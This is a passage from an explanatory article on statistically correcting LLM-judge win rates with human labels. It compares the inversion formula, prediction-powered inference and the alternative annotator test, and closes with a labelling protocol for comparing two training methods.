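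Lee and colleagues worked out when the inversion beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's two accuracies are equal, each must exceed about 85%, even at a win rate of 50%, the most favourable case. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval comparisons involving GPT-4, so whether the inversion helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

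The correction can also damage a ranking that was already right. Lee and colleagues ranked six models using Chatbot Arena votes, with 10% of the votes as the labelled sample, across 100 random splits. Correction raised the share of splits in which the ranking exactly matched the human one from 0% to 37% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and from 7% to 40% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With GPT-4.1, it lowered the share from 86% to 46%, because the errors in the estimated accuracies outweighed the bias that correction removed. When the labelled sample was 40% of the votes, correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

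### Why accuracies from another comparison can mislead

Reusing a and b from earlier work would save human labels, but a judge's accuracy depends on which models it compares. The DPO study's published figures imply these accuracies for GPT-4 with the simple prompt, always against PPO at temperature 0:

| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | Accuracy when people preferred the opponent | Accuracy when people preferred PPO at temperature 0 |
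|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 77% |
| SFT | 55% | 94% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 47% | 94% |

Correcting DPO's 47% win rate with the accuracies from the SFT comparison would have given 84% instead of 58%. The samples were small, but a win rate anywhere near 84% is implausible given the human data.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem on questions with known answers. Two judges, including Mistral Large, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of judge accuracies widened this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Using separate judge accuracies for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points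 ahead.

Fiedler recommends reporting a + b − 1 for each model, with an interval, and checking whether it differs between models. A difference warns that a shared correction may be wrong, but finding no clear difference doesn't guarantee that the correction is right. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner.

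### Prediction-powered inference

The inversion uses the labelled sample only to learn the judge's accuracies and ignores how often people chose A in it. Prediction-powered inference uses that information directly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues and describes a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation. The estimate is the judge's average on the unlabelled prompts plus the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

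estimate = judge's win rate on unlabelled prompts + (human win rate − judge's win rate on labelled prompts)

In the example, people picked A on 56% of the labelled prompts and the judge picked it on 46%. Adding this 10-point difference to the judge's 47% win rate gives an estimate of 57%. If the labelled prompts are a random sample, this correction cancels the judge's bias on average. The researcher does not need to know the cause of the bias, such as whether the judge scores short answers lower or favours its own style.

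The price is the noise in the measured difference. The judge and people disagreed on 30% of the labelled prompts, which gives a margin of about 8 points, slightly worse than with human labels alone. A tuned version called PPI++ therefore gives the judge less weight when it is a poor guide:

estimate = human win rate + λ · (judge's win rate on unlabelled prompts − judge's win rate on labelled prompts)

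With λ = 1, this is the ordinary estimate, and with λ = 0 it is the human win rate alone. The value with the smallest variance depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts are related, and here it is about 0.37. The table compares the methods on the same invented data:

| Method | Win rate of A | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,800 prompts | 47% | ±2 |
| People alone, 200 prompts | 56% | ±7 |
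| Inverted formula | 58% | ±16 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 57% | ±8 |
| Tuned version | 56% | ±6 |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest margin of error because that margin ignores the judge's bias, and it is the only method that puts B ahead. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Fiedler, 2026) also found the tuned version more efficient than the inversion, especially with weak judges. The tuned version was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests too. In mathematics, it correctly found no clear difference. In biology, it put the right model ahead, but with a very poor judge it estimated the lead at 15 points instead of 4.8.

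Lee and colleagues prefer the inversion because it still works if people choose A more often in the labelled sample than in the full test, as long as a and b stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case. This difference matters when researchers reuse old labels. But when they compare two new models, they can draw the labelled prompts at random from the test, which removes the main reason to accept the inversion's much wider interval.

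### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. It covers unbiased methods that use randomly drawn human labels, treat the judge as a black box and receive a verdict for one side or the other. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, these methods can make each human label worth at most

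1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. The share of labels saved is therefore at most ρ². In the example, ρ² is 0.17, so the judge could replace no more than 17% of the human labels.

Their best-known result is that a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. This holds if the judge agrees with the correct verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task. The condition suits a new model that is better than its judge, on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. It does not hold for two training methods with a 55% win rate and a judge that agrees with people 70% of the time, because the judge's agreement rate is higher than the win rate. The general limit still applies, and it is stricter here. A judge that is 70% accurate for both methods can save at most 16% of the labels, and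 it would need an accuracy above about 85% to save more than half.

In practice, this correction has reduced the need for human labels only modestly. On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues calculated that adding GPT-4's verdicts would have helped less than doubling the number of human labels for each of the six models, even though GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons without ties.

High agreement does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose people prefer A on 90% of prompts, and a judge picks A on a random 90% without reading the answers. It agrees with people 82% of the time and reports the right win rate, but its verdicts don't help predict which answer people prefer on a given prompt, so they save no human labels. Agreement does not rule out a large bias either. If a judge agrees with people on 70% of prompts and the human win rate is 58%,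 the judge's win rate could be anywhere from 28% to 88%, depending on the direction of its errors.

Researchers can further reduce the number of labels they need by recording a judge's confidence instead of only its verdict. This consistently helped in Dorner and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, though for the strongest model the judge still did not cut the labels needed by more than half. Larger reductions are possible when judging is much easier than answering, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

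### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether a model can replace a human rater, which is a different problem from correcting a win rate. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the remaining people.

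Suppose that on 100 items, the judge matches the other raters better than Anna does on 20, Anna matches them better on 15, and they do equally well on 65. The judge is at least as good as Anna on 85% of items, and Anna is at least as good as the judge on 80%. The difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance. But because human labels cost more, the test subtracts an allowance ε from Anna's score. With ε = 0.1, the test compares 85% with 70%, and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01). The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

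Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques, and at least one combination passed on nine of ten datasets. That count is generous because it takes the best of many attempts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often a particular judge passes. Its version of the test doesn't require the same people to rate every item. It replaces one of three human labels on each item with the judge's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 35% passed with the default prompting method and 47% with each judge's best one. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when people barely agree with each other, because there is then little shared judgment for the model to preserve.

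A judge can pass either test and still distort a win rate. If its mistakes are fewer than each person's but always favour A, it can agree with the group more than any one person does and still overrate A. Passing therefore supports using the judge's individual labels, but its average still needs correcting.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

Human labels are most useful where the judge's verdict is uncertain, for example when it changes with the order of the answers. Suppose the judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 700 of 1,000 prompts, and picks model A on 350 of those. Human raters judge the other 300 and pick A on 195. A's combined win rate is 545 out of 1,000, or 54.5%. Dropping the 300 uncertain cases would have given 50%.

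Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge abstain can bias an evaluation if the judge's uncertainty is related to how well the evaluated model performs. Having people label the cases where the judge abstains avoids this bias, but the judge's consistent verdicts still need checking. If people also label a random 200 of those 700 consistent cases and pick A 4 percentage points more often than the judge did, the correction adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points, bringing A's win rate to 57.3%. This correction applies prediction-powered inference only to the cases the judge decided.

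### A protocol for comparing two training methods

The number of labels depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a true win rate of 55%, without ties, an experiment with an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level needs about

(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · 0.497)² / 0.05² ≈ 780

human verdicts, each on a different prompt. With 380 verdicts, the chance would be only about 50%. If a fifth of the verdicts are ties that count as half a win, about 630 are enough, because ties reduce the variance.

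The next table shows how these numbers change with a judge that is equally accurate for both methods. The last column assumes tuned prediction-powered inference with unlimited judge verdicts.

| Judge's accuracy | Win rate the judge would report | Judge verdicts needed without correction | Human labels needed with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 52% | 4,900 | 660 |
| 80% | 53% | 2,200 | 500 |
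| 90% | 54% | 1,200 | 280 |

With ten unlabelled prompts for every labelled one, the values in the last column rise to about 670, 530 and 330. The uncorrected verdicts are reliable only if the accuracies are equal, which a researcher cannot know without human labels.

AlpacaFarm paid its crowd workers $300 per 1,000 judgments. At that rate, 780 labels would cost about $235, and a judge with 70% accuracy would save about $36. For a final comparison of two methods on ordinary requests, having people judge everything is simpler. A judge is more useful when experts have to do the labelling, or during development, when researchers compare dozens of versions.

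A comparison that uses both could proceed as follows:

1. Give both methods the same starting model, preference data and tuning effort, and train each several times. A win rate compares two trained models, and another random seed might change the result.
2. Choose the test prompts, sampling settings, tie rule and number of labels before seeing any verdicts.
3. Have three people label about 100 separate prompts. Use these to choose the judge and its instructions, run the alternative annotator test and estimate how many labels the judge can save. Leave these prompts out of the final result, since the judge was chosen to fit them.
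4. Generate answers to several thousand new prompts, dividing them among the training runs, and have the judge compare each pair in both orders.
5. Draw the prompts for human labelling at random from this set. For a true win rate of 55% and a judge with 70% accuracy, label about 670. Use one rater per prompt and many raters overall, and hide which method wrote which answer.
6. Calculate the win rate with tuned prediction-powered inference. Report it with its interval, alongside the human-only result, the judge's raw win rate and its accuracy for each method.
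7. If the interval includes 50%, report that the experiment did not find a winner. Adding labels until one appears would make a false result more likely, unless the analysis allowed for this from the start.
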